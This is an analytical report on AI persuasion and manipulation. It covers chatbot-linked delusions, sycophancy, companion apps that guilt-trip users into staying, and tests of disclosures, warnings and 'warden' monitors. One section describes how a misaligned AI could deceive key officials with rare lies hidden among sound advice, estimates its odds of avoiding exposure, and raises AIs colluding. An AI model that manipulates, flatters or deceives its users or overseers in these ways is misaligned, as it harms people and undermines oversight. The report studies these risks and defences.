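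The figure could also be too low. It covers one week, and different people will show signs in different weeks, so the total over a year must be higher. It also leaves out delusions that occur without other symptoms of psychosis or mania, and many of the cases in the press fit that description. The main problem is that there is no comparison group. Without knowing how often similar people who don't use chatbots show the same signs, nobody can say whether ChatGPT raises the rate, lowers it or makes no difference.

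The Claude figures are better evidence of harm, because the 0.048% refers to conversations in which people said or did something suggesting they had come to believe a falsehood, about 720 in a single week. Some people cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of these beliefs, and most showed no regret. Sharma and colleagues consider the figure a lower bound, since few people return to a chatbot to report what they did next. But a language model made these judgements from single conversations, and it couldn't check whether a belief was new or lasted beyond that day.

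The risk was also higher in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those on software.

The hospital figures almost certainly miss most cases, because doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots and patients may not mention them. Østergaard calls his team's 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg". Only 11 of the 38 cases mainly involved delusions. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

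### Companion apps

Apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer chatbots as friends, romantic partners or fictional characters. Moore and colleagues cite surveys in which 16% of American adults said they had used AI for companionship, and 52% of teenagers said they did so regularly. Companies have an interest in keeping these users talking.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit which found that five of six major companion apps responded to users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation. The chatbots tried to make users feel guilty, hinted that they would miss something, or described physically holding them back. These tactics significantly increased engagement when researchers tested them on a sample of the general population. However, the experiment measured how long people stayed, not what they believed.

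The same review describes a more reassuring trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. But the trial is weaker evidence about people who grow attached to a companion, because they have usually sought one out, perhaps out of loneliness, rather than been assigned one.

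*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used it intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship and confide in it more by the second survey. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

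The effect was tiny, though. People who used the chatbot one standard deviation more intensively than average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. Each standard deviation of time with others went with about 0.14 standard deviations of well-being, so the loss of well-being through less time with others was about 0.02 standard deviations (0.17 × 0.14). The researchers measured chatbot use and time with others in the same follow-up survey, so it is just as possible that people with less company turned to the chatbot. Nearly two thirds of the original participants had also dropped out, and the survey has no data on how they fared.

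Attachment to a chatbot may still affect a user's beliefs. In the Claude study, risky conversations more often led to signs of actual distortion when the user was emotionally attached to the chatbot or treated it as an authority. Attachment may make people easier to mislead, or the same people may be prone to both attachment and distorted beliefs. If attachment does make people easier to mislead, a company that deliberately slanted its chatbot would have the most influence over the users most attached to it.

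There will probably be many more such users. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts what share of adults would use AI at least daily for companionship, emotional support or simulated relationships. Their median forecast was 15% by 2030 and 30% by 2040, up from 6% at the time. If the risk to each user stayed the same, five times as many users would mean five times as many people harmed. But the risk may well change, because it depends on how sycophantic future models are, and because the first people to use AI companions may be lonelier than those who follow.

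### Do chatbots cause delusions or shape them?

Psychiatrists disagree about the role chatbots play in delusions. Hamilton Morrin of King's College London and his colleagues reviewed 20 media reports for *Lancet Psychiatry*. Mint's *The dangers of sycophantic AI* reports that they concluded chatbots might validate or amplify delusions, especially in vulnerable people. They found it unclear whether chatbots could bring on psychosis in people who aren't already vulnerable. Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă* reports that Morrin prefers the term "AI-associated delusions" to "AI psychosis", partly because there is no evidence so far of other psychotic symptoms such as hallucinations.

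Sceptics point out that delusions have always incorporated the technology of the day. In 1919, psychiatrists described patients who believed an "influencing machine" was tormenting them, and *AI psychosis is not a new threat* notes that later patients believed they were receiving messages from the radio and television. Besides the 28 patients whose psychosis was linked to chatbot use, the Vanderbilt records include another 28 who had delusions about AI, with no sign that they had ever used a chatbot.

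Even among those who had used a chatbot, it seldom seemed to cause the first symptoms. It made existing symptoms worse in 64% of the cases and was only the subject of the delusion in 21%. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He started spending most evenings alone with a chatbot only after doctors had diagnosed him and begun treatment.

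Others, like Torres, had no psychiatric history. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) report a new case of psychosis in a woman who hoped that a chatbot could bring back her dead brother. According to López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, she had worked on language models, and the chatbot told her, "You're not crazy." Among the Vanderbilt patients, 61% of those with AI-linked psychosis were in their first episode, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI.

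This evidence is inconclusive. Everyone who develops psychosis has a first episode, often in early adulthood, so having no history of psychosis doesn't prove that someone wasn't vulnerable. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, suggests that people in a first episode are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, which would lead them to a chatbot after the illness had begun. The timing of the cases is also weak evidence. The researchers note that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but more than half of the study period also fell after that release, and chatbot use was growing throughout.

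The sceptics' evidence has weaknesses too. Raters judged whether a chatbot had "amplified" symptoms by reading doctors' notes and using a scale that nobody has clinically validated. Doctors usually meet the patient after the crisis and rely on someone's memory of whether the chatbot use or the symptoms came first. Some psychiatrists now hope to study patients' chat logs instead.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Many people have odd suspicions that never become delusions. In tportal's *AI chatbotovi pod povećalom*, the Columbia psychiatrist Ragy Girgis says the worst outcome is that such a person becomes fully convinced, because that is hard to reverse. Unlike a radio, a chatbot answers at any hour and usually agrees. If a suspicion would have faded but a chatbot turned it into a lasting conviction, the person was already vulnerable and the chatbot still did the damage.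 This seems the most plausible explanation for many of the cases.

### Has severe individual harm already happened?

The threshold for severe individual harm is hundreds of documented cases caused largely by AI use. The Human Line Project has collected enough cases to meet it if most of them qualify. But the reports come from people who believe a chatbot harmed them or a relative, and nobody knows how many of those affected would have become ill anyway.

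The strictest reading would count only people whose delusions a chatbot set off. At Vanderbilt, that could be at most 4 of the 28 patients, or one in seven. The same fraction of 300 cases would be about 43, well short of hundreds. A fairer reading would also count people whose passing suspicions became lasting beliefs because a chatbot kept confirming them, which would include many of the cases in which the chatbot "amplified" symptoms.

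The documented cases are also a small part of the total. If ChatGPT had done serious and lasting damage to only 1% of the 560,000 people flagged in one week, that would be 5,600 people. The 1% is a guess, but even if it were 50 times too high, the number would still be over 100. Severe individual harm has therefore very probably happened already, although the documentation doesn't yet include the comparison with similar non-users needed to prove it.

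Companies could supply much of the missing evidence from tests like the one OpenAI ran before the April 2025 release. They could check whether users who got the more sycophantic version showed more signs of delusion than the other users.

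## Could far more capable AI overcome human resistance to persuasion?

The experiments so far tested AI systems that will be long out of date by 2045. In 2023 AI was about as persuasive as ordinary people, and by 2026 it was beating champion debaters, so its persuasiveness could change substantially again over the next nineteen years. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) expected conversational AI to keep getting more persuasive in the near future, but they also pointed to influential theories of communication in which human psychology sets hard limits on how far anyone can persuade another person. A forecast of belief control depends heavily on whether such limits exist.

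### What another tripling of claims would cost

The simplest way to make AI more persuasive would be to have it make more factual claims, since these already seem to persuade people. In the 2026 experiments, AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down, and the faster version moved opinion by 4.2 points more. Newer models may be making even more claims. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot made 2.01 claims per message, 2.9 times as many as the models in the 2025 study made with the same persuasion instruction.

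In the 2026 experiments, persuasiveness rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each tripling of claims should add a little over 4 points. But each tripling also triples the amount people have to read. The full-speed AI wrote 294 words per reply over about 6.5 replies, or about 1,900 words per conversation. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. At that speed, 1,900 words take 8 minutes.

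| Claims per conversation | Words to read | Reading time | Extra shift over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (measured) | 350 | 1.5 minutes | – |
| 37 (measured) | 1,900 | 8 minutes | 4.2 points |
| 111 (extrapolated) | 5,700 | 24 minutes | about 4 points |
| 333 (extrapolated) | 17,200 | 72 minutes | about 4 points |

Going from 12 claims to 37 moved opinion about 0.65 points further for each extra minute of reading. Tripling the claims again, to 111, would add only about 0.25 points a minute, and the reading alone would take longer than a typical conversation in the experiments. The AI could write more concisely, as the slowed-down version did. That would cut the reading time for 111 claims to about 14 minutes, but people would have to take in eight claims a minute. Moving opinion 50 points by adding claims would take about nine triplings and more than 2,600 hours of reading, even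 if the pattern held that far, which it surely wouldn't.

This limits the tactic of piling up claims in a single conversation, but not persuasion in general, because nobody knows why more claims go with more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, that people may treat many arguments as a sign of a strong case, or that a longer list is more likely to include one that convinces a particular person. If people mostly need to hear the right argument, an AI that could predict that argument would need one claim instead of 37. A more capable AI could also spread its arguments over months, or earn so much trust that people followed its advice without asking for arguments.

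### Unlimited time for each person

Friends and partners probably influence people far more than campaigns do, partly because they spend more time with them. Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, argued that personal attention was the scarce resource in earlier attempts at persuasion and that AI could make it plentiful. On this view, AI could have a very large effect without being superhuman, if it were as persuasive as a charismatic, opinionated spouse and gave everyone as much time as a spouse does. Talking to a chatbot for an hour a day for a year takes as long as about 1,500 of the 14-minute conversations in the experiments. The cognitive scientist Tom Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, similarly thinks AI's advantage is that it can hold ordinary conversations on a huge scale, though he thinks this is mostly a good thing.

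Barnes also responds to the finding that persuasion fades, arguing that an AI doesn't need to change people's minds permanently if they trust it and come back before the effect wears off. Some companion apps are good at holding people's attention. Burtell and Woodside cite a study by the makers of Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot, which found that sessions with the chatbot averaged 23 exchanges, compared with nine in text conversations between people.

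The best-known sceptic is Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research agency CNRS. Much like Simon and Tadepalli, he argued in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours that persuasive AI would mostly fail because it wouldn't get people's attention. He conceded that the philosopher Peter Singer would be "way more persuasive" if he could talk to each of his readers, but couldn't see how anyone would do this on a large scale. Chatbots have since made individual conversations possible on that scale, so this part of his case now looks weaker.

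However, persuasion rarely fills the time people spend with a chatbot, which is probably why hidden persuasion did so little in Kalla's experiment. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue more generally that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so improving the AI can't remove them. A user's limited interest in tax policy is one example. Barnes also notes that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, although most Americans presumably talked with friends and family throughout. This suggests that closeness alone converts few people, but it doesn't show what years of consistent pressure from one side would do, because friends often share a person's politics or disagree with one another.

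### Practice on millions of people

An AI company could record the result of every conversation and train its model on what worked, whereas a canvasser rarely finds out whether a conversation changed someone's vote. Barnes calculated that $100 million would cover 30 million ten-minute chats with people paid $20 an hour. That is more than 500 times as many conversations as the researchers used in 2025 to train the reward model that made a small Llama model 50% more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues have kept most of their 2026 transcripts private, partly because someone could use conversations labelled with their effects to train a persuasive model.

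More data may not help as much as it has in other fields. An AI can become superhuman at chess by playing against itself, but it can't learn to persuade people without evidence about people. Burtell and Woodside describe an AI that learned a no-talking version of the strategy game Diplomacy purely by playing against itself. It beat humans in two-player games but did extremely badly when it played among programs that had learned from human play.

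Barnes points out that lasting changes of belief are also harder to track than answers given right after a conversation. A model trained on immediate ratings could become excellent at getting people to agree politely. Its developers could instead reward beliefs that last six months, but each round of testing would then take six months, and only 38 rounds would fit one after another between 2027 and 2045. This would slow learning but not prevent it, because each round could compare millions of approaches and an AI that could accurately simulate people might skip some rounds.

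Barnes gave rough probabilities for three levels of ability. She put 15% on an AI that about half the people it talked to would trust over any other source for the next few days, even after someone had warned them that it might lie and fake evidence. She put 30% on a companion that could influence about half its users as much as a charismatic partner would, and 30% on an assistant that about half its users would trust over their friends.

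She called these "very made-up numbers". They are her estimates of the chance that $100 million of extra work could produce each ability at least a year before AI can make strategic plans over long periods. They are low partly because she thought strategic AI might come first, and they aren't forecasts for 2045.

### Wariness that evolved

Mercier mainly argues that people evolved to be hard to fool. Communication lasts only if both sides benefit from it on average. If listeners had usually lost out by believing what others told them, they would have evolved to stop listening. He thinks chimpanzees are close to that state, since they generally ignore a person who points to something for them. Humans can accept far more information from one another because they also check it, comparing it with what they already know and judging whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. *Epistemic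 Vigilance*, an earlier article by Sperber, Clément, Mercier and colleagues, proposed that people have a set of mental mechanisms for this checking.

If he is right, a more persuasive AI may not have an easy weakness to exploit. When people think someone may be tricking them and they can't check, they tend to keep the beliefs they have. Mercier agreed with his interviewer that a world full of convincing fakes would produce mass stubbornness and indifference rather than conversion.

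An obvious objection is that people evolved to deal with other people, not AI. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, argues that AI shows signs of trustworthiness that used to be hard to produce. A person who can explain tax law fluently has usually studied it, and one who patiently helps a stranger for an hour probably means well. A language model can easily be fluent and patient whether or not it is right. It also has no visible motive, unlike a salesman on commission, so people may never become suspicious.

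The 2026 persuasion experiments support part of this. Participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. So wariness did little to help participants detect individual falsehoods, although about half of those who started out opposed still weren't won over.

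Maynard accepts that much of people's wariness is learned, such as the scepticism of advertising they developed during the twentieth century. They could also learn to distrust AI, much faster than they could evolve to distrust it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. But to learn distrust, people need some sign that the AI's advice was bad, and they often won't get one.

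Mercier's interviewer compared modern information to junk food, which exploits tastes that once served people well. Mercier replied that even most overweight people eat only about 10% more than they need. But a small excess kept up for years is how people become obese. Persuasion could add up in the same way, although the follow-up studies suggest that most of its effect disappears between conversations.

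Evolution may also have left much less room for improvement in persuasion than in mathematics, because humans have competed to influence one another for as long as they have had language, while mathematical skill hardly affected anyone's survival. In the 2026 experiments, people within the same group of persuaders differed little in skill, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.7 points. At human speed, AI did no better than the best human persuaders.

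But evolution was limited to brains that can't write 300 words in a second or remember a million conversations. AI's lead in typed conversation came from abilities that natural selection never had a chance to produce. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) reports that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted AI wouldn't beat humans at persuasion, and argues that the evidence is already proving them wrong. The evidence does contradict their prediction for typed conversations about policy, but none of the experiments tried to get people to act seriously against their own interests, which is probably harder.

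Barnes notes that some people with brain damage become certain that impostors have replaced their family, so a human mind can hold a belief firmly against overwhelming evidence. But brain damage causes only a few such delusions, and she thinks it would be much harder to induce a chosen belief. She wonders whether beliefs about whom to trust are easier to induce than others, which might help explain cults.

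Mercier accepts that people can be persuaded. *Book Review*, a critical essay on his *Not Born Yesterday*, quotes him as saying that persuasion takes "long-established, carefully maintained trust, clearly demonstrated expertise, and sound arguments". A very capable assistant could spend years honestly earning trust and demonstrating expertise.

### An adviser that is nearly always right

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) argues that an AI could persuade people through its record of being right, and that the common picture of a brilliant salesman is wrong. In its example, a politician's AI warns her about an infrastructure bill. She ignores the warning, and the mistake costs her state $40 million. Later the AI falsely tells her that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. She has no particular reason to doubt this more than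 the AI's many earlier surprising claims that turned out to be true.

Such a lie is hard to catch partly because it is hidden among many sound recommendations and honest mistakes. Suppose an AI gives a minister 1,000 recommendations in a year, of which 980 are sound, 19 are honest mistakes and one is a deliberate lie. Checking them all at half an hour each would take 500 hours, or about twelve working weeks. If she checks 100 at random, she has a 10% chance of checking the lie. Even if she finds it, she will probably take it for a mistake, because only one in 20 of the errors is deliberate. A colleague who checks nothing will get more done and may overtake her.

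The best reply is that people don't check claims at random. A minister about to dismiss an old friend would ask other people first, and she would check a claim more carefully if it conflicted with years of experience. The essay's answer is that those people may also rely on the AI. The chief of staff's impression, the think tank's graphs and the angry emails from voters could all trace back to the same system. That is possible, but it requires the AI to influence nearly everything she reads.

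People would believe the AI's lie because of its track record, but every lie that someone discovered would damage that record. An AI that lied about most subjects would soon lose the trust it depended on. According to the essay, AI probably couldn't convince people of something like 1 + 1 = 3, and would probably succeed only with claims slightly beyond what people now consider reasonable. The trust argument therefore supports the idea that AI could deceive people with rare, well-chosen lies much better than the idea that it could control their beliefs.

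The main exception is questions where people never find out who was right. Barnes's imagined assistant earns trust on everyday matters that users can check, and they come to rely on it for questions they can't. It could be honest about train times and tax returns but slanted about a foreign war, and no failed prediction would expose the slant. This could plausibly lead to mass influence, although users would still hear other accounts of the war.

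### A few well-placed people

An AI pursuing its own goals might need to persuade only one person rather than the public, such as a minister, a general, the head of an AI company or the engineer who decides whether it is safe to release. Hackenburg and colleagues mention AI auditors as possible targets. Blake Lemoine had roughly that job when he came to believe that LaMDA was sentient.

Average effects are a poor guide to this question because an AI could spend months on one person, learn what he worries about and influence his staff. It could also choose whichever of a hundred suitable people seemed easiest to persuade. Such people increasingly use AI at work. In January 2026 the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network, and that leading models would soon be on all of its networks, including classified ones.

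But powerful people have advisers, rivals and security services, and one failed attempt could expose the whole scheme. Suppose each official the AI approaches has a 2% chance of being won over and a 5% chance of exposing it, and the AI keeps trying new officials until one or the other happens. Its chance of succeeding before being exposed is 2 / (2 + 5), or 29%. If officials mistake nearly every attempt for an ordinary error and only 0.5% expose it, the chance rises to 2 / (2 + 0.5), or 80%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the danger depends as much on whether people recognise and report manipulation as on how persuasive the AI is.

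Winning over five officials could be more dangerous than shifting a million voters by a few points, even though it wouldn't count as mass influence or belief control and few people would call it brainwashing. It could also lead to mass influence if one of the five controlled a popular chatbot.

### Rival AIs, friends and experience

If everyone has access to a persuasive AI, opposing sides' efforts might cancel each other out. Mercier compares this to American newspapers. A town's only newspaper could get away with errors, but in towns with several, rivals would point them out. In the conspiracy experiments, a second chatbot more than reversed the false beliefs the first one created.

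But that second chatbot had read the whole conversation, which a rival company's chatbot normally couldn't do. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* adds that a rival AI would also need a reason to expose the lie, and that AIs with different goals might still collude. Even if two AIs argued in front of a user, she might side with her favourite, dismiss the dispute as a glitch or stop trusting both. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides of a debate rent their AI from the same few companies, those companies can tilt the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

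Deeply held beliefs also depend on more than arguments. Over the past 40 years, many people in Western countries have changed their minds about gay marriage. Mercier thinks this happened because everybody discussed it for a long time, with family, friends and colleagues as well as through the media, though he says nobody really knows. A chatbot would be only one influence among these. Mercier also suspects that a message tailored to one person won't spread, because her friends may not find it convincing when she repeats it.

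An AI could get around some of this by talking to her friends too, giving each of them different reasons for the same conclusion. She might even come to care about a companion chatbot's approval. But whoever controls the AI would have to change the minds of whole circles of friends at once, including people who use a different chatbot or none. That is much easier for a government that can ban other chatbots than for a company.

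### What researchers could test now

Researchers could settle some of these disputes with existing models, volunteers and harmless beliefs. Others depend on systems that don't exist yet.

| Question | What researchers could test now | What depends on future systems |
|---|---|---|
| Do repeated conversations add up? | Have people talk to a persuasive AI every week for a year, then ask them again six months later | A companion with a spouse's influence over most of its users |
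| Why do more claims persuade? | Vary the number of claims while keeping length and speed the same | An AI that can reliably predict the one argument a person needs |
| Does trust hide a lie? | Give people an adviser that is right 98% of the time, and see who acts on one false tip | An adviser so much better than people that nobody can check it |
| Can AI win over key people? | Have an AI try to mislead trained auditors in a simulated safety review | A misaligned AI that can plan in secret for months |
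| Do rival AIs cancel out? | Let an honest and a dishonest AI argue in front of the same person | Powerful AIs that choose to collude |

The trust experiment would be the most informative. In the earlier studies that tracked trust over several questions, participants could judge their adviser because they learned the right answer each time or were sometimes already sure of it. Outside a laboratory, people often have to act without learning the right answer.

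Forecasters would learn more from positive results than from negative ones. If today's AI can get most people to accept a false tip, a better one in 2045 presumably could too, unless people have become warier. If today's AI fails, it may just not be good enough yet.

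## Which protections reduce AI persuasion and manipulation?

A chatbot's effect on users' opinions falls by about half when they learn that it may be trying to persuade them. Telling them only that it is an AI makes no measurable difference, although lawmakers have relied heavily on requiring this disclosure. Most protections that work need the cooperation of the company or government running the chatbot, so they are weakest when that operator is trying to persuade users.

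### Telling users what the chatbot is, or what it wants

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested whether telling people this makes a chatbot less persuasive. In the week before the rule took effect, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The researchers had picked policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive.

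The chatbot behaved the same way for everyone, but participants saw different notices. One group saw none. Another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation. A third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

Opinion moved 12.6 points without a notice, 13.1 points with the label and 6.3 points with the instructions. The researchers could rule out a change of more than 3.7 points in either direction from the label. The label probably failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one. A label might matter more on social media, where readers often can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote a post.

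The researchers estimated that seeing the instructions reduced persuasion on all 60 issues. Participants who saw them argued back more, liked the chatbot less and favoured tougher penalties for the campaign behind it. Even so, the chatbot moved their opinions about as far as the professional canvassers did in the experiments comparing AI with human experts, though this comparison is rough because the issues were different.

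The notice would probably weaken honest campaigns too. The chatbot was told to persuade with facts and evidence, and the experiment didn't test whether people still accept good arguments after such a notice. A health ministry that used a chatbot to recommend vaccination might lose half the chatbot's effect and annoy people. The notice could become less effective as users get used to seeing notices. On the other hand, participants had to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot, whereas in real life some people would leave after seeing the notice.

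### A general warning

A warning doesn't need to reveal a particular chatbot's instructions. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a few sentences that a school or newspaper could write. Participants read that language models can sound confident while being wrong, that someone can instruct the models to persuade, and that the models may present only one side of an issue.

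In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed either housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The warning reduced the change in their opinions by 48%, with a plausible range from 37% to 60%. That was only about 2 points on a scale of 0 to 100, because the conversations had changed opinions less than in the British study. Also telling some participants which side the chatbot would take made no detectable further difference, so people may mainly need a reminder that a chatbot can have a motive.

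The warning may have removed more than 48% of the real persuasion. The chatbot usually argued against a participant's starting view, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, even if nobody has argued with them. That drift would look like persuasion in both groups, and no warning could prevent it.

Participants' trust in AI in general fell by less than one point, which could be due to chance. This is mildly reassuring, but Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether the warning also made people reject accurate information. The warning also appeared just before the conversation, and a school lesson years earlier might have a much smaller effect.

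### Warnings during the conversation

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful goal, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of the participants saw a warning that it could be manipulative. From then on, their screen flagged replies that used tactics such as flattery or false scarcity, and they could open a flag to see the tactic and the goal it might serve.

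With the flags, beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal instead of 15.3, a reduction of 78%. Users mostly resisted without confronting the chatbot. Fewer than one in twenty of their messages challenged its motives, and about 40% showed no resistance.

This was the largest reduction in any of the experiments, but it would be hard to achieve in real life. The flags were accurate because the chatbot had to plan its tactic before each reply and the interface could read the plan. Smith and colleagues also tried having a language model identify the tactics from the conversation alone, but its labels matched those of human raters barely more often than chance. The raters themselves agreed only moderately, so part of the difficulty is that people differ on what counts as manipulation. The opening notice may also have caused much of the reduction, given how well a general warning works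 by itself.

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a second model, the "warden", that reads the conversation and sends the user private advice when it detects possible manipulation. The warden doesn't need access to the chatbot's plans, and it can't block or change what the chatbot writes.

In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI adviser: whom to hire, which files to let a coding assistant open, which business strategy to present and which investment fund to choose. In two of the four, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high broker's fee. People made the choice that served this goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Nobody made the decisions without an adviser, so it is unclear how many would have made that choice anyway. Someone choosing at random among the three funds would pick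 the one the adviser was promoting a third of the time.

When the adviser in this experiment had no hidden goal, the warden reduced the share of people who made the appropriate choice by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, for instance, it sometimes misclassified an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths as manipulation.

Whether a warden is worth having therefore depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose that being manipulated and being put off good advice are equally costly, and that a share *m* of conversations are manipulative. The warden's benefits and costs are equal when

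35 × *m* = 8.6 × (1 − *m*)

This gives *m* = 8.6 / 43.6, or about 20%. The warden does more harm than good if fewer than one conversation in five is manipulative, which seems very likely for today's popular chatbots. The 8.6 is an imprecise estimate from a small study, and a missed warning can be much worse than a false alarm. Even so, a warden looks more useful for large investments than for everyday questions.

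| Protection | Result without it | Result with it | Share of the effect remaining | Effect on honest help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" label | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | All of it | Not tested |
| Label plus the chatbot's instructions | 12.6 points | 6.3 points | 50% | Not tested |
| General warning | – | 48% smaller change | 52% | Not tested |
| Flags on manipulative replies | 15.3 points | 3.3 points | 22% | Not tested |
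| Warden | 65.4% of choices | 30.4% of choices | 46% | 8.6 percentage points lower |

The "remaining" column is only a rough guide, because the experiments used different subjects and measures. Each experiment also measured its results in the same session as the conversation, so the results don't show whether the protection lasts.

The warden result is the most relevant to 2045, when users may need protection from AI systems far more capable than they are. The warden was an older and weaker model than the adviser. In simulations with AI systems in place of users, manipulative advisers achieved their hidden goals 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the adviser. So protection may not require a model as capable as the manipulator. But honest advisers lost more in the simulations, about 15 percentage points, and nobody had trained the manipulative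 models to get past a warden.

### What the law forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts somebody's behaviour and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so changing a person's beliefs isn't enough by itself. For manipulative techniques, the system must also impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made.

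A chatbot that talked a lonely pensioner out of his savings would probably meet these conditions. One that secretly swayed two votes in every thousand might not, because no individual voter would be obviously harmed. A regulator could still argue that voters were harmed as a group. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by researchers at Google, argues that companies should use a broader standard when they test their models. It treats even failed manipulation as harmful, and notes that small harms to individuals could add up to a large one for society.

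The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses mass influence more directly. It names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The concern is that a model could help someone strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must assess this risk for their most powerful models and keep it at an acceptable level. But they do most of the assessing themselves, and Meta refused to sign.

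American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on self-harm and requires a notice whenever a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. It also requires companies to remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours.

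These laws mainly address severe individual harm, and the procedures for suicidal users could plausibly save lives. Reminders that a companion isn't human look less promising, because most users presumably know this already. The British experiment used policy arguments, though, and a reminder might work differently on someone who has talked to a companion all night.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* suggests a better model for regulators in the EU rules on political advertising, which require each advertisement to name its sponsor and, if it uses personal data, to explain how its audience was chosen. A similar rule for chatbots would make campaigns disclose their intent and the instructions they gave the chatbot, the kind of notice that halved persuasion. The rule would work only if someone could check that the disclosed instructions were the real ones.

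### What the companies test

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangers the company must check for before it releases a model. According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list in April 2025 and now monitors for manipulation after release instead.

OpenAI narrowed the framework to severe new dangers that would be immediate or impossible to undo. It said it would instead handle persuasion through rules for model behavior, limits on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. This is somewhat reasonable, because persuasion usually works slowly and a company can withdraw a model that turns out to be manipulative.

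Critics called the decision a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, released later that month, illustrated their concern. The old persuasion tests might well have missed the problem, but the update reached many people before OpenAI withdrew it. Without a comparison group, monitoring after release also can't show whether the chatbot changed anyone's mind. OpenAI signed the EU code, so it still has to assess its most powerful models for harmful manipulation.

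By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025 as a "critical capability level", the level at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines this level as the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, where severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls the threshold exploratory and may change it substantially. It recommends fairly moderate security for such a model, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

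Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) compared people who talked with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them with people who read flashcards arguing for one side. It measured how many of the 610 participants changed their opinions, signed a petition or offered to donate money. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the flashcards on most measures but not detectably better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google concluded that it was far below the framework's threshold. However, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than the older model.

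*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* extended these tests of Gemini 3 Pro to 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Besides public policy, the tests covered investment, where participants chose between two fictitious funds, and health, where they chose between two fictitious food supplements. Some versions of the chatbot had instructions to use manipulative tactics, while others had only a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive anyone.

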